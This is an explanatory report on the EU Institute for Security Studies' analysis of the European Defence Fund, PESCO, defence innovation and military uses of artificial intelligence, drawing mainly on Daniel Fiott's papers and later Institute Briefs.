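# The EU Institute for Security Studies on the European Defence Fund and defence innovation

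## What are the EU Institute for Security Studies and the European Defence Fund?

The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, or the Institute) is an EU agency that analyses foreign, security and defence policy. The European Defence Fund (the Fund) is an EU budget programme that has co-financed cross-border military research and development since 2021. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs the Fund. The Institute writes about the Fund but has no part in managing it. From 2016 to 2022, Daniel Fiott, an analyst at the Institute, wrote much of its work on the Fund, on a framework for joint military projects called Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), and on new military technologies, including artificial intelligence.

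### An agency that studies its own Union

The Institute opened in 2002. The member states' governments, acting through the Council of the European Union, set its present rules in *Council Decision 2014/75/CFSP* (2014), which replaced an act of 2001. The Institute has its own legal personality, headquarters in Paris, a liaison office in Brussels and, according to the European Union's official profile, 40 staff. A Board with one representative from each member state approves the work programme and the budget, and the vote on the budget must be unanimous. The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, chairs the Board and gives the Institute "operational direction", while the Political and Security Committee, a body of national ambassadors, supervises it politically. The Commission has a seat on the Board but no vote. Member states pay for the Institute in proportion to their gross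 national income.

The Institute assesses the policies of the Union it belongs to, under a Board of the governments that help to make those policies. The 2014 decision also guarantees the director and the analysts intellectual independence and forbids the supervisors to interfere with it. The director hires the analysts, though the Board must be told of each appointment in advance. These rules offer real protection, but readers have to judge from the papers how freely an analyst writes about a programme that the governments on the Board set up.

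The Institute gets some of its money from the Commission for specific projects. The EUISS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) names three, on cyber diplomacy, foreign interference and global security threats. None is about the Fund, but the Commission runs the Fund as well as paying for these projects.

The Institute publishes short policy papers called Briefs (22 in 2024), shorter Commentaries, and Chaillot Papers, which are long studies in a numbered series that had reached 185 by September 2024. Its *Defence industry* page lists Fiott's Brief on artificial intelligence with Gustav Lindstrom (2018), Fiott's Chaillot Paper on the Fund, *Strategic Investment* (2019), and several Fiott studies labelled "Analysis". The European Parliament commissioned some of those studies, including one from 2019 on how parliaments could scrutinise the Fund.

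Each Brief carries a notice that its views are "solely those of the author(s)" and do not necessarily reflect those of the European Union. "The Institute argued" is therefore shorthand for what one of its authors argued in a Brief, and never describes an official EU position.

Fiott was fairly close to the policy he analysed. According to the CSDS's profile *Daniel Fiott*, he was a Senior Analyst at the Institute, contributed to the EU Global Strategy and helped draft the Strategic Compass, the defence strategy the EU approved in March 2022. (researchportal.be's *Daniel Fiott* lists him as the Institute's Security and Defence Editor for the same years.) The Compass treats the Fund as a central means of defence cooperation. His involvement gave him an unusually good view of how the policy came about, but it also means his Institute papers are not an outsider's assessment.

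Fiott is now an assistant professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), where he heads a programme on defence, investment and innovation at the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS). Dates alone do not fully separate his work for the Institute from his work at VUB. *Publications List* (Fiott, 2025) includes papers on the Strategic Compass from both employers in 2022, and an academic press published his book *Defence Industrial Cooperation in the EU* in 2019, while he was still at the Institute. His 2025 data brief on the Fund's first four years is VUB work.

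### From two trials to a seven-year programme

The Fund responds to an old complaint that European governments plan their defence and buy equipment separately, so their industries duplicate one another's work. Sebastian Clapp's briefing for the European Parliament, *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*, puts the collaborative share of defence investment and procurement at only 18% in 2021. The EU first used two small precursor programmes to test whether its own money could change this. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR) had €90 million for research, and the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) had €500 million for developing equipment.

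The Fund took over from both under *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which was adopted in April 2021 and took effect retroactively from 1 January. The Fund runs until the end of 2027. Its general objective is to make Europe's defence industry more competitive, efficient and innovative. This should contribute to "strategic autonomy", the EU's ability to act in security and defence without depending on outside powers.

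The Fund finances research actions and development actions. Research actions are meant to produce new knowledge and must focus exclusively on defence. Development actions turn knowledge into new or upgraded equipment through design, prototypes, testing and certification, but do not extend to production. The European Commission (2021) stated in a factsheet at the launch that the Fund does not cover acquisition, so governments have to buy the finished equipment by other means.

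The Fund must spend between 4% and 8% of its budget on disruptive technologies for defence. The regulation defines these as enhanced or completely new technologies that radically change defence, for instance by making existing ones obsolete. The Fund began with €7.95 billion, so the range is roughly €318 million to €636 million over seven years.

### Three figures for one budget

In 2018 the Commission proposed €13 billion for the Fund, but the governments and the Parliament settled on €7.953 billion, about 61% of that. Clapp rounds the sum to €8 billion, with €2.7 billion for research and €5.3 billion for development.

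Other documents give the Fund's budget as about €7.3 billion because the EU has since moved money into and out of it. According to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), the EU moved €400 million from the Fund to a secure satellite communications programme, €260 million to ammunition production, €10 million to joint procurement and €1.5 billion to the planned European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), a separate scheme to strengthen the industry. The Fund received €1.5 billion from the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), an EU initiative for critical technologies. These transfers leave a budget of €7.283 billion. Clapp treats the last two as a single increase that never reached the Fund's own projects because the EU earmarked it for EDIP, which has the same effect on the budget.

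The law itself gives another figure, €9.453 billion, because a February 2024 amendment added the €1.5 billion from STEP and the text does not deduct the money that left the Fund. The €8 billion that legislators agreed at the start is the right figure to compare with the original request. €7.3 billion is closer to what the Fund can spend on its own projects.

The Fund may not continue in its present form after 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal the Fund's regulation and move defence research and innovation into a broader European Competitiveness Fund.

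### Who may apply, and who decides

Companies, universities and research organisations apply as a consortium, which normally needs at least three members from three countries. These can be EU member states or "associated countries" that take part on agreed terms. At least three members, in at least two countries, must also be independent of one another, so a single corporate group cannot meet the minimum with its subsidiaries. Disruptive-technology projects and feasibility studies are exempt from these minimums.

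Every recipient must have its seat and executive management in the EU or an associated country, and must use facilities there for the project. A company controlled from elsewhere is normally ineligible unless its host government approves guarantees that the foreign owners cannot obstruct the work, see sensitive information or take control of the results. Clapp gives the example of Avio Aero, an Italian subsidiary of the American company General Electric, which takes part in two projects.

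Norway was the only associated country for most of the Fund's existence. An amendment of December 2025 added Ukraine to the regulation's list, subject to the conditions in Ukraine's association agreement with the EU. The European Commission's guide for applicants, *The European Defence Fund in detail*, still lists only Norway.

The money moves in a yearly cycle:

1. The Commission's department for defence industry and space drafts a work programme, which sets the research topics, the types of equipment and the sums available. National experts help to write the topics, including the functions that the equipment should perform.
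2. A programme committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft. Norway, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Defence Agency also attend. If the committee delivers no opinion, the Commission may not adopt the programme.
3. The Commission publishes calls for proposals, and independent experts help it to evaluate the bids. Member states vouch for the experts' security credentials, and the Commission keeps their names secret.
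4. The Commission screens the leading proposals for ethical problems, takes its award decisions through the same committee and signs the grants, usually by the end of the year after the call.

Governments therefore have a say in both what the Fund pays for and who receives the money. The Commission justifies this influence by arguing that national armed forces are the only buyers and users of the results. The European Parliament has a much smaller role. It co-wrote the regulation and receives annual progress reports, but it has no vote on the work programme or the awards.

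On 30 June 2021 the Commission adopted the Fund's first annual work programme, with 23 calls worth €1.2 billion, as Agence Europe reported in *EU adopts first European Defence Fund annual work programme*. The money comprised €930 million available for 2021 and €290 million from the 2022 budget. The first projects began work only in early 2023.

### What the EU pays, and what PESCO adds

The EU's share of a project's costs depends on the stage of the work. The Fund can pay all the eligible costs of research, feasibility studies and design. Its share falls to 20% for a system prototype, a model that can demonstrate performance in an operational environment. It rises to 80% for testing, qualification (proof that a design meets its requirements) and certification by a national authority.

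The Council set up PESCO in December 2017 as a political and legal framework in which participating member states accept binding commitments, such as raising their defence budgets in real terms, and carry out joint projects. The Fund can provide EU money for these projects. To link the two, the regulation allows an extra ten percentage points of funding for a development action that forms part of a PESCO project. The table applies these rates to €50 million of eligible costs.

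| Development activity | Basic EU ceiling | EU share of €50 million | With the PESCO bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 100% | €50 million | €50 million (no room for a bonus) |
| System prototype | 20% | €10 million | €15 million |
| Testing, qualification or certification | 80% | €40 million | €45 million |

Clapp calls this a "10% co-financing bonus", which understates its effect for prototypes. The extra ten percentage points raise the EU's contribution by half when the base rate is 20%, as it is for prototypes, but by only an eighth when the base rate is 80%.

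Including smaller firms from other countries can earn a larger bonus than PESCO. The bonus is twice the share of the costs that goes to small and medium-sized firms in countries where none of the larger recipients is established. If the consortium behind the €50 million prototype gives such firms €5 million of the work, or 10%, the EU rate rises by 20 points, double the PESCO bonus. Another ten points are available if mid-sized companies, those with up to 3,000 staff, receive at least 15% of the costs. The bonuses are capped at 35 points in total, so the EU can pay at most 55% of this prototype, or €27.5 million.

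The consortium must show where the rest of the money will come from, whether from national governments or from the companies themselves. From the prototype stage onwards, it must also provide documents from national authorities showing that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way. This condition is meant to keep the Fund from paying for equipment that no army wants, but the regulation does not oblige those countries to buy. The EU does not own the results of development projects, and member states decide whether to allow their export.

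In 2025, Clapp counted 53 of the Fund's 162 projects, about a third, as belonging to a PESCO project. One of them, EU HYDEF, is linked to the PESCO project TWISTER and aims to develop an interceptor against missile threats expected after 2035.

PESCO is one of several arrangements through which governments try to plan together before they spend. The European Defence Agency says in *EDA delivers value for Member States* (2026) that it helps governments identify shared priorities, harmonise their requirements, and develop and buy equipment jointly. The Capability Development Plan (CDP) sets out the military capabilities that member states have agreed to prioritise. The Coordinated Annual Review on Defence (CARD) compares national defence plans to find gaps and opportunities for cooperation.

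The CDP matters most for the Fund, because the regulation requires funded projects to be consistent with the priorities governments have agreed in that plan. The work programme also takes NATO's priorities into account. It is less clear how tightly these priorities bind national ministries. Clapp cites experts who think the Fund and PESCO will work well together only if the EU selects PESCO projects more strictly and governments build the joint plans into their national ones.

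## What did Daniel Fiott and his colleagues say the Fund should achieve, and has it done so?

Fiott wanted the Fund to move defence technology from the laboratory to European armed forces. He also wanted the EU to judge this spending on political as well as economic grounds. So far the Fund has succeeded in getting companies and researchers from different countries to work together. It has been much less successful at producing equipment, and its projects are struggling to pay for prototypes. Fiott warned in 2017 that projects tend to fail at this stage.

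### The valley of death

Fiott gave his warning in April 2017, in a two-page paper called *Funding EU defence cooperation* (EUISS, 2017). The Fund was then only a proposal, with one budget for research and another for developing equipment, and Fiott wanted to know how a project would move from research to development. He used the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale of maturity from basic research at the bottom to full use at level 9. The Commission planned to treat levels 0 to 3 as research and levels 4 to 9 as development.

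Many projects stall between research and finished equipment, in what people in the field call the "valley of death". Prototypes and tests are expensive and may fail. Armed forces often make no commitment at the start or cannot agree on what the equipment should do, and sometimes nobody has a workable plan for selling it. Fiott wrote that in many cases billions of euros had gone into research that never produced better equipment. An EU grant can help pay for a prototype, but it can do much less to get armed forces to commit themselves or agree with one another.

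Fiott described two views of where the EU's money would do most good. One favoured extending research funding from TRL 3 up to TRL 7, where a demonstrator shows the technology works, and keeping development funding for the last two levels. The other favoured concentrating support around TRL 3 and 4, when an idea becomes a first prototype and needs testing.

Suppose a small company has shown in a laboratory tank that its new sonar can find buried sea mines, and three navies are interested. If the EU extends research funding to TRL 7, the company can build a demonstrator and test it at sea. Because a minehunting demonstrator is plainly military, the Fund would not be repeating civilian research. But the navies may not state their detailed requirements until they see it working. If one then wants it to go deeper and another needs it to fit a smaller boat, the company has to redesign a nearly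 finished product. Fiott noted that costs tend to rise when military requirements arrive this late.

If the EU concentrates on early prototypes instead, it pays for the company's first models and for time in a test centre, which small firms often lack. The navies can settle depth and size while changes are still cheap. But at this stage a sonar for buried objects is as useful to a pipeline operator as to a navy, and Fiott warned that early funding might lose its defence purpose. Someone would still have to pay for the sea trials.

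Fiott suggested that an existing EU investment fund might pay for prototypes and testing, since many test centres do both civilian and military work. He also suggested that a separate sum for developing equipment, then estimated at €5 billion a year, could pay for demonstrators, cover unforeseen costs and serve as an "end-user guarantee". The European Defence Fund spends about €1 billion a year on research and development combined, and it does not guarantee sales.

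The Fund's rules take something from both views. The EU can pay for all of the research and design, but only part of the cost of a system prototype. According to the European Commission, this gap is meant to draw in national money and so commit governments to using the results. This is a reasonable answer to Fiott's point about uncommitted customers, but it depends on governments paying their share.

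### Political reasons for spending

Fiott took up broader questions in *Strategic investment* (EUISS Chaillot Paper 156, 2019). He asked how the EU should balance economic and political factors in its defence industrial policy, what strategic considerations lie behind its investment in defence innovation, and how its institutions can turn that investment into usable capabilities. He devoted a chapter each to competitiveness, innovation as a possible way to offset adversaries, and the "valley of death".

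Fiott cautioned against justifying investment in Europe's defence industry on economic grounds alone. If an American missile is cheaper than a European one would be, there is no commercial reason to develop the European one, but there may be a political reason if the American government could restrict how buyers use the missile or whether they may pass it on.

Fiott had also addressed this problem in two Briefs. The first, from November 2018, compares the EU's defence initiatives since 2016 with competing ideas of what strategic autonomy means, according to the EUISS. "The poison pill", from June 2019, examines the imbalance between the American and European defence markets, and the US laws and regulations that give Washington discretionary power. At the time, Washington and the EU were in dispute over access to each other's markets. The Fund has included foreign-owned companies. In 24% of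 the projects from its first three calls, at least one participant is based in, or controlled from, a country outside the programme.

There is little evidence that the Fund has increased autonomy. When the Commission asked governments how well the Fund contributes to their technological autonomy, 37% answered "very well", 38% "well" and 25% "moderately well", but they were giving opinions about unfinished projects. The Fund supports work on capabilities that Europe lacks, such as interceptors for hypersonic missiles and satellites that give early warning of a launch. But researchers at IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, point out that many EU air forces rely on the American F-35 as their most modern combat aircraft, and that governments are pursuing some critical future systems outside EU schemes. The Fund's first projects began in 2023, so it could hardly have changed that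 yet.

### More partners, and more shared research

The Commission, which runs the Fund, published its own interim evaluation of it in June 2025, relying heavily on what participants and governments said. No project under the Fund had finished, and the regulation set neither starting values nor targets for the official indicators. In Fiott's 2017 chart, a technology takes at least nine years to get from first idea to full use, so a project that started from scratch in 2023 would not be expected to reach full use before 2032.

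The evaluation's best evidence concerns joint research. European countries spent about €250 million on collaborative defence research in 2022, before the Fund's first projects began. The Commission estimates a total of €580 million for 2025, of which the Fund provides €300 million. Spending on other collaborative research rose slightly over the same period, to €280 million, so the EU money does not seem to have displaced it. In 15 member states, the Fund's first-year grants roughly equalled or exceeded the whole national budget for defence research and development.

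The Fund has also kept attracting applicants. Fiott (2026), writing at VUB after leaving the Institute, compiled the results of its first five calls:

| Call | EU money | Projects | Participating entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €1.2 billion | 61 | 692 |
| 2022 | €832 million | 41 | 550 |
| 2023 | €1.2 billion | 61 | 670 |
| 2024 | €910 million | 62 | 625 |
| 2025 | €1.07 billion | 57 | 634 |

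Fiott adds the last column up to 3,171 "unique entities", but this counts an organisation once for each year it takes part. The first three rows add up to 1,912, whereas the Commission found 1,366 different participants in those calls. The Fund's reach is still wide. Every member state except Malta has taken part, and 286 of the participants in the 2023 projects were new to EU defence funding.

Fiott concluded that the Fund had established a "genuinely European framework" for collaborative research and development. He also acknowledged that the public data do not show how successful any project has been, and hoped the Commission would publish the results. The Commission may have trouble doing so because it has accepted security arrangements under which it does not automatically see a project's documents and findings. Its own officers complain that this makes results hard to track.

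It is harder to establish whether all this cooperation has reduced duplication. The evaluation cites academic work that found "signs of consolidation" in the European defence market, but it has no earlier baseline for comparison. Fiott's colleague Jan Joel Andersson questioned how bad the problem was. In the EUISS Brief *Buying weapons together (or not)*, Andersson (2023) examined joint purchases and purchases that countries make in parallel, and argued that European countries probably collaborate far more on acquiring weapons than people think. In a companion Brief, *Building weapons together (or not)*, he asked how fragmented the industry really is and whether having fewer producers is always better. If Andersson is right, a rise in the number of joint projects is a poor measure of savings, because some of the separate projects they replace may have been worth having.

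### Who pays for the prototype, and who buys it

The Fund does help projects survive. At least 20 that began under the precursor programme EDIDP received further money from the Fund, and defence companies told the Commission that it had rescued several from the valley of death. But projects can stay in development for many years. Five countries began work in 2009 on a system to stop drones colliding with other aircraft. EDIDP later supported the work, and the Fund awarded money for another phase under its 2023 call.

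Money from national governments is the weak point. The share of project costs that the EU grant does not cover rose from 11.55% in the 2021 call to 15.91% in 2022 and 28.72% in 2023, because more projects were reaching the prototype stage. Companies said no EU-funded defence project had all its other funding arrangements in place when the grant was signed. Some projects still lacked them several years after starting.

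The delay often comes from negotiations between governments. They usually need a memorandum of understanding before they can sign national contracts, and they say reaching one takes more than two years. The hardest part tends to be intellectual property. Under the Fund's grants, companies own what they develop, but governments that contribute money want rights to use it, and sometimes to pass it on. The company with the mine-detecting sonar could therefore win its grant and then wait two years while three navies argued over the rights. A small firm may not be able to carry the cost for that long, even if a large contractor could. Some projects have lost another 10 to 18 months waiting for licences to send information to their own partners in other countries.

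Some results have still reached armed forces. Belgium and the Netherlands have ordered 12 minehunting ships that carry unmanned systems developed with EU support. Ukraine uses the ground robot from iMUGS, an EDIDP project, to clear minefields, evacuate casualties and carry supplies. The project worked on autonomous functions for an existing vehicle, so the EU cannot take all the credit. The most promising case within the Fund itself may be the European Patrol Corvette, a warship project that has received €215 million over two calls for proposals. France, Italy, Spain and Greece have formally expressed interest, and some of them have set money aside to buy the ship.

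Beyond such cases, the evidence is mostly about intentions. Half of the governments that answered a Commission questionnaire said some results of the Fund or its precursors were already being procured or probably would be soon, and the other half said it was too early to tell. One third of the companies that replied had seen interest from military users or other signs of a market. Fiott's 2017 complaint about uncommitted customers still applies, because governments' letters of intent are not binding and some companies doubt they will get orders even if their products meet the requirements.

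### Is the money spread too thinly?

The average project has 19 participants from eight countries, and some have more than 50. The Commission admits that very large consortia can spend much of a small grant on coordination. Large companies blame the size of consortia on the selection rules, which give double weight to new cross-border cooperation. The Commission replies that applicants could earn the same credit by bringing partners in as subcontractors.

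Luigi Scazzieri, a senior policy analyst at the Institute, sees this as a choice the EU has to make between concentrating money on a few projects, which would deliver capabilities more efficiently, and spreading it widely. Scazzieri (2025) writes in *Rebuilding Europe's defences* that the Fund has been very good at creating partnerships, but that many of those involved think its money is too dispersed and its link to governments' priorities is sometimes unclear. The rules require such a link, but the Commission's evaluation notes that the agreed priorities are often less detailed than a call for proposals needs to be, so a great many projects can qualify.

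Critics also say the large countries get too much. In the 2025 call, France, Italy, Spain and Germany supplied 409 of the 634 entities, nearly two-thirds. Over five years French organisations have led 72 of the 282 projects, and the French company Thales has taken part 105 times. But Estonia has led nine projects, and Cyprus had 20 entities in the 2025 results, almost as many as Finland. Small and medium-sized firms make up 43% of participants but receive about 20% of the money.

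These criticisms are in tension. If the Fund backed fewer and bigger projects, most of the money would probably go to the companies able to lead them, most of which are in the large countries. The consortia are wide partly to give companies elsewhere a share. That may have been worthwhile while the EU was building support for a new programme, but it is harder to justify when armies need the equipment soon.

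Lappas (2025) argues in *Adapting not emulating* that governments have too much influence over the choice of research topics. He writes that the Fund seems to put broad participation and national industries ahead of efficiency, and only two of the 33 topics in the 2025 call were open to ideas on any theme. He accepts that set themes tell industry what governments want. This is a considerable advantage because the Fund's projects struggle to find buyers, but it leaves less room for inventions that ministries haven't thought to request.

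In 2026, Fiott argued that the EU needs a larger budget, better continuity from research to purchase, and more tolerance of failure. He criticised a "bean-counting" mentality and said that even "funding failure" adds to Europe's innovation base. This is slightly at odds with his earlier worry about research that never helps the soldier, though the two views can be reconciled if the failure is technical. Engineers learn something from a sonar that turns out not to work, but the money is mostly wasted if it works and nobody buys it. The Fund's published data do not distinguish technical failures from working products that nobody buys.

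PESCO has a worse record. IRIS (2026), a French institute for international affairs, examined the 83 projects launched over eight years and concluded that PESCO had neither become the main framework for European defence cooperation nor strengthened European defence. IRIS held the member states responsible because they set the objectives. The official *PESCO projects progress report* (2025) cites growing participation as confirmation of PESCO's value, but more countries can join a project without bringing it closer to completion.

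The Fund has become PESCO's main source of practical support, and 71% of the Fund's development money goes to projects that obtained the PESCO bonus. That figure may overstate the connection, because the Commission used to award the bonus by comparing the descriptions of the Fund project and the PESCO project. It has asked the government coordinating the PESCO project to confirm the link only since 2025.

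### From research to orders and production

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the wait for new equipment a bigger problem. It also changed the Fund's spending somewhat. Fiott counted five ground-combat projects from before the invasion and 15 from the 2023 to 2025 calls. Many participants now want smaller, faster projects, with the constant feedback from soldiers that Ukrainian manufacturers get. Others told the Commission that the Fund should stay focused on the long term, because other EU schemes deal with emergencies. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues in *EDF 2.0* that Europe must bring inventions to market sooner without giving up long-term research.

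Analysts at the Institute have turned their attention towards getting equipment ordered and built. Scazzieri observed in 2025 that the number of key weapons in Europe's major armies had barely changed since 2023, partly because new equipment was replacing what they had given to Ukraine. He favours cooperation among small groups of countries that already see threats in the same way. Finland and Latvia, for example, started a joint programme for an armoured personnel carrier in 2020. Five more countries have since joined, and together they have ordered 1,000 vehicles. Scazzieri also accepts that parallel national purchases will sometimes work better than a joint one, which is close to Andersson's position.

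EU money can encourage such orders. Scazzieri cites a Commission figure that just over €300 million of EU funds supported €11 billion of joint purchases under EDIRPA, a short-term scheme. EDIRPA is not quite comparable with the Fund, because it helped governments to buy products that already existed, and some of those governments would surely have bought them anyway.

The EU's next attempt to connect research with purchasing is the European Defence Project of Common Interest, in which several countries would develop, produce and buy a major capability together. In *European Defence Projects of Common Interest*, Blockmans and Fiott (2026) write that the Fund and PESCO have "achieved limited integration" and that pooling demand could allow cooperation on a much larger scale. Fiott judged the Fund more favourably when writing alone three months later. Scazzieri was more cautious about the new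 projects in a November 2026 EUISS Commentary, naming fragmented priorities and inadequate funding as obstacles.

The Institute published a Brief on supporting Ukrainian arms production in April 2024 and another on a deeper industrial partnership with Ukraine in September 2026. *Better use of joint ventures can accelerate Ukraine's integration into the EU* argues for companies that Ukrainian and European firms own together. Factories in Ukraine are exposed to Russian attack, and a lasting ceasefire could leave them without enough orders. Joint ventures based in the EU would give Ukrainian firms safer production, access to European technology and an easier route into European procurement. The EU currently treats such a venture as an ordinary European company and gives it no particular help.

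The EUISS suggests that future EU programmes could favour ventures in which the Ukrainian partner contributes essential designs or production know-how. It also wants member states to consider framework contracts and advance commitments to buy the output, so that firms can expand and attract private investors. These commitments would serve much the same purpose as the end-user guarantee Fiott suggested in 2017, but they would come from the governments placing the orders.

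## What has the Institute said about artificial intelligence and other new military technologies?

The Institute's analysts have argued since 2018 that Europe's armed forces should make more use of new technology. In 2018 they worried mainly that Europe might miss out on artificial intelligence, but by 2026 their main worry was that European forces already depended on American software, satellites and data services. The EU has put about €1.7 billion of the Fund into digital and disruptive technologies. In October 2026 it adopted AGILE, a much smaller programme that is supposed to get money to companies within months.

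### AI as a strategic enabler

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Fiott and Lindstrom (2018) asked how AI could help the EU deal with security threats. Gustav Lindstrom was then the Institute's director. They called AI a "strategic enabler", meaning that it improves other systems and is not a capability in its own right. They preferred to speak of AI-enabled cyber defence, for example, or AI-ready robots. They also thought AI differed from enablers such as fuel or electricity because it changes how people make decisions in a conflict.

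Most of the Brief concerns EU missions abroad under the Common Security and Defence Policy. Fiott and Lindstrom sorted the uses of AI in these missions into detection, preparation and protection. Under detection, they noted that the EU Satellite Centre already used AI to find ships in satellite images and measure their length. A counter-piracy operation could also use it to look for vessels behaving oddly. Under preparation, software could rank the options for a new mission by cost, staffing, effect on local people and likely casualties, although it would do this less well where past data were scarce. Under protection, troops in hostile territory might use AI-enabled loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they have a target.

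The "enabler" label does not fit the loitering munition very well, because software that picks a munition's target does part of the weapon's job, whereas software that measures ships leaves a person to decide what to do about them.

Fiott and Lindstrom also saw uses for AI in developing equipment. It could predict a prototype's performance and maintenance costs, which would help at the stage where Fiott had warned that projects tend to fail. Robots could make up for a shortage of skilled workers in arms factories. Other software could look for new suppliers or search the EU's databases of military equipment for gaps and duplication.

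The Brief's warnings are short. If an AI system acted outside the limits people had set for it, it would be unclear who was accountable, and the conflict might get worse. An enemy might compromise an AI-enabled weapon and cause indiscriminate attacks, and the technology could spread to armed groups and criminals. Fiott and Lindstrom raised ethical questions about using AI to track and target individuals, and about facial recognition at borders, but did not propose rules for either. The Brief is mainly a case for adopting AI, and it ends by asking whether the EU could risk missing the "AI revolution".

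### Many articles, few patents

Fiott and Lindstrom searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for the term "Artificial Intelligence" and found about 62,000 articles published since 2008. The EU, which then had 28 members, had produced 19,051 (30.7%), compared with 9,671 for China and 9,572 for the United States. The United Kingdom, which has since left the EU, accounted for 3,547, so the other 27 countries would still have had a clear lead.

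Fiott and Lindstrom conceded that such counts are a poor guide to how much a country invests in AI, and especially to whether the research is useful for defence. A single search term also misses papers that use only narrower terms, such as "machine learning". Europe looked weaker on patents. The European Patent Register listed just over 200 related to AI, many of them filed by non-European manufacturers. Fiott and Lindstrom concluded that Europe was good at basic research but might not be turning enough of it into products.

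### What has dated since 2018

Fiott and Lindstrom expected AI-enabled equipment to take time to mature. They wrote that AI could read data but had limited ability to interpret it, so people would still have to do much of the interpretation and reasoning.

The point about reasoning is out of date. The leading AI models of 2026 work through long technical problems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An army may still want an analyst to check a model's interpretation of drone footage, but the reasons are now reliability and responsibility. Military use has also moved quickly. Teer and Spatafora (2025) report in *When Stars Align* that Ukrainian companies are developing machine-learning software for attack drones and air defence, and that they upgrade weapons rapidly after hearing how they performed in battle.

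The Brief was right that most progress would come from civilian companies. It named Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the big investors, and all three now sell cloud services that armed forces use.

### New systems, new weaknesses

Fiott (2020) paid more attention to the risks in *Digitalising Defence*, published in March, arguing that armed forces become more vulnerable as they become more connected. In 2009, for example, a computer worm called Conficker infected French naval systems and grounded Rafale fighter jets. Smart watches can also reveal where soldiers are based.

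Quantum communication could make messages extremely hard to intercept without detection, but it still needs physical links. An enemy who cannot hack the messages has more reason to attack the infrastructure that carries them. Fiott saw a strong case for testing how European forces would cope with only analogue equipment.

Fiott also worried about who owned cloud computing infrastructure. American companies held about 70% of the $96 billion global cloud market in 2019, and Chinese companies held 7%. In the most extreme case, he wrote, this concentration might reduce a military's access to its own information. With the market divided this way, a European defence ministry had little choice if it wanted a large European supplier. The market shares cover all kinds of customers, so they do not measure how much military data American companies held.

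Sharing data was another problem. Branches of the same country's armed forces often stored and used data differently, and many European militaries shared little or no data with one another. Fiott suggested a "common European defence data space", modelled on nine that the Commission was planning for civilian fields such as health and energy. It could help cut the cost of procurement, equipment and personnel.

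Fiott did not think the EU needed a new PESCO project on digital technology, because many existing projects already dealt with it. Governments could instead report their progress through CARD, the EU's review of national defence plans, and through the plans they submit each year under PESCO. This would fill a gap, since the EU had no clear picture of how digital its members' armed forces were. Fiott admitted that critics might call the idea timid or object to more paperwork. They would have had a point, because reporting that two armies have incompatible systems does not make either of them change.

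### Should defence budgets pay for new industries?

In December 2025, when defence budgets were rising quickly and NATO members had pledged to spend 5% of GDP, Joris Teer and Giuseppe Spatafora argued that governments should put some of this money into dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They said Europe would get better weapons and new industries from the same spending.

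They rely on three precedents. In the early Cold War, the US government bought chips for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft, and the Apollo contract helped Fairchild Semiconductor's revenue grow fortyfold. China put public money into missiles, chips and batteries, and now has 24% of the world chip manufacturing market. Ukraine has funded many start-ups since 2022, and 500 domestic companies now supply 96% of its forces' drones.

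These cases show that a determined government can create an industry, but they are weaker evidence for using defence budgets to do it. Apollo was a civilian programme. China also used subsidies, local-content requirements and barriers against foreign companies. Ukraine is fighting for survival, so its army immediately buys what works. All three succeeded, and the Brief does not examine military research that failed to produce a civilian industry. One national government also made the decisions in each case, whereas the EU has 27 governments.

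Teer and Spatafora accept that governments will have to lead, and that dual-use research must compete with urgent needs such as ammunition. They list several EU schemes that already support dual-use research, but say these split up the funding, are too bureaucratic and confuse applicants. They want the schemes to work more like DARPA, the American military research agency, with independence, flexibility and tolerance for risk. The Fund would have to change a great deal to fit that model, because national representatives vote on its research topics and awards.

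### Who controls the software?

The Institute's most detailed recent work on defence technology is Clotilde Bômont's chapter in *Defending Europe, Deterring Russia*, a June 2026 Chaillot Paper by Everts, Scazzieri and colleagues. Bômont writes about the "infostructure" of defence, meaning the networks, data stores, software, sensors and command systems that modern forces need to fight.

Much of the military software Europe uses is American. The F-35 fighter relies on software updates and mission data that the United States largely controls, so a political dispute could limit how European air forces use their own aircraft. At least ten EU countries have government contracts with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Bômont says these dependencies arose mostly because Europe lacked alternatives, and rarely because governments chose them strategically.

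European governments have made matters worse by building separate clouds and data systems that do not work together, and they pay several times over to integrate them. Fiott described much the same problem in 2020. Procurement is also so slow that some digital tools may be obsolete by the time they enter service.

Bômont wants the EU to help European technology companies grow, buy jointly and faster, and link purchases more closely to the projects it funds. She also urges armed forces to accept "good enough" systems, which meet a specific need without offering the best possible performance. These might include an AI model built for one task or a commercial sensor.

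That advice is sensible, but it may conflict with her wish for independence, because the product that is good enough and available today will often be American. Ukraine's use of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, is an example from her chapter. Starlink kept Ukraine connected when Russia invaded, but also left it reliant on a foreign company.

Bômont and Fiott largely agree about how technology reaches the military. Fiott and Lindstrom expected it to come from civilian companies, and Bômont wants armed forces to adopt civilian inventions more quickly. Teer and Spatafora are more interested in how military spending creates civilian industries. Their economic argument also differs from Fiott's in 2019, when he warned against justifying defence investment by economics alone. A government that followed Fiott might pay extra for a European cloud service to keep control of its data,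 while one that followed Teer and Spatafora would also ask whether the service could find civilian customers.

None of the later authors discusses who is accountable when an AI system goes wrong. This omission matters more than it would have in 2018, because they are urging governments to buy such systems quickly.

### What the EU has funded

The EU's early projects made modest use of AI. Ocean2020, funded by the precursor programme PADR, aimed to give navies a better picture of what was happening at sea. It combined data from many sources and demonstrated how unmanned vehicles and sensors could work together. Fiott and Lindstrom mentioned AI only as a possible later improvement to this work. The ground-robot project iMUGS went further by developing autonomous functions.

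The sums were also small. Fiott reports that PADR set aside €7.5 million for emerging technologies such as quantum computing in 2019, and that its sister programme EDIDP offered €17.7 million for cyber defence in 2020.

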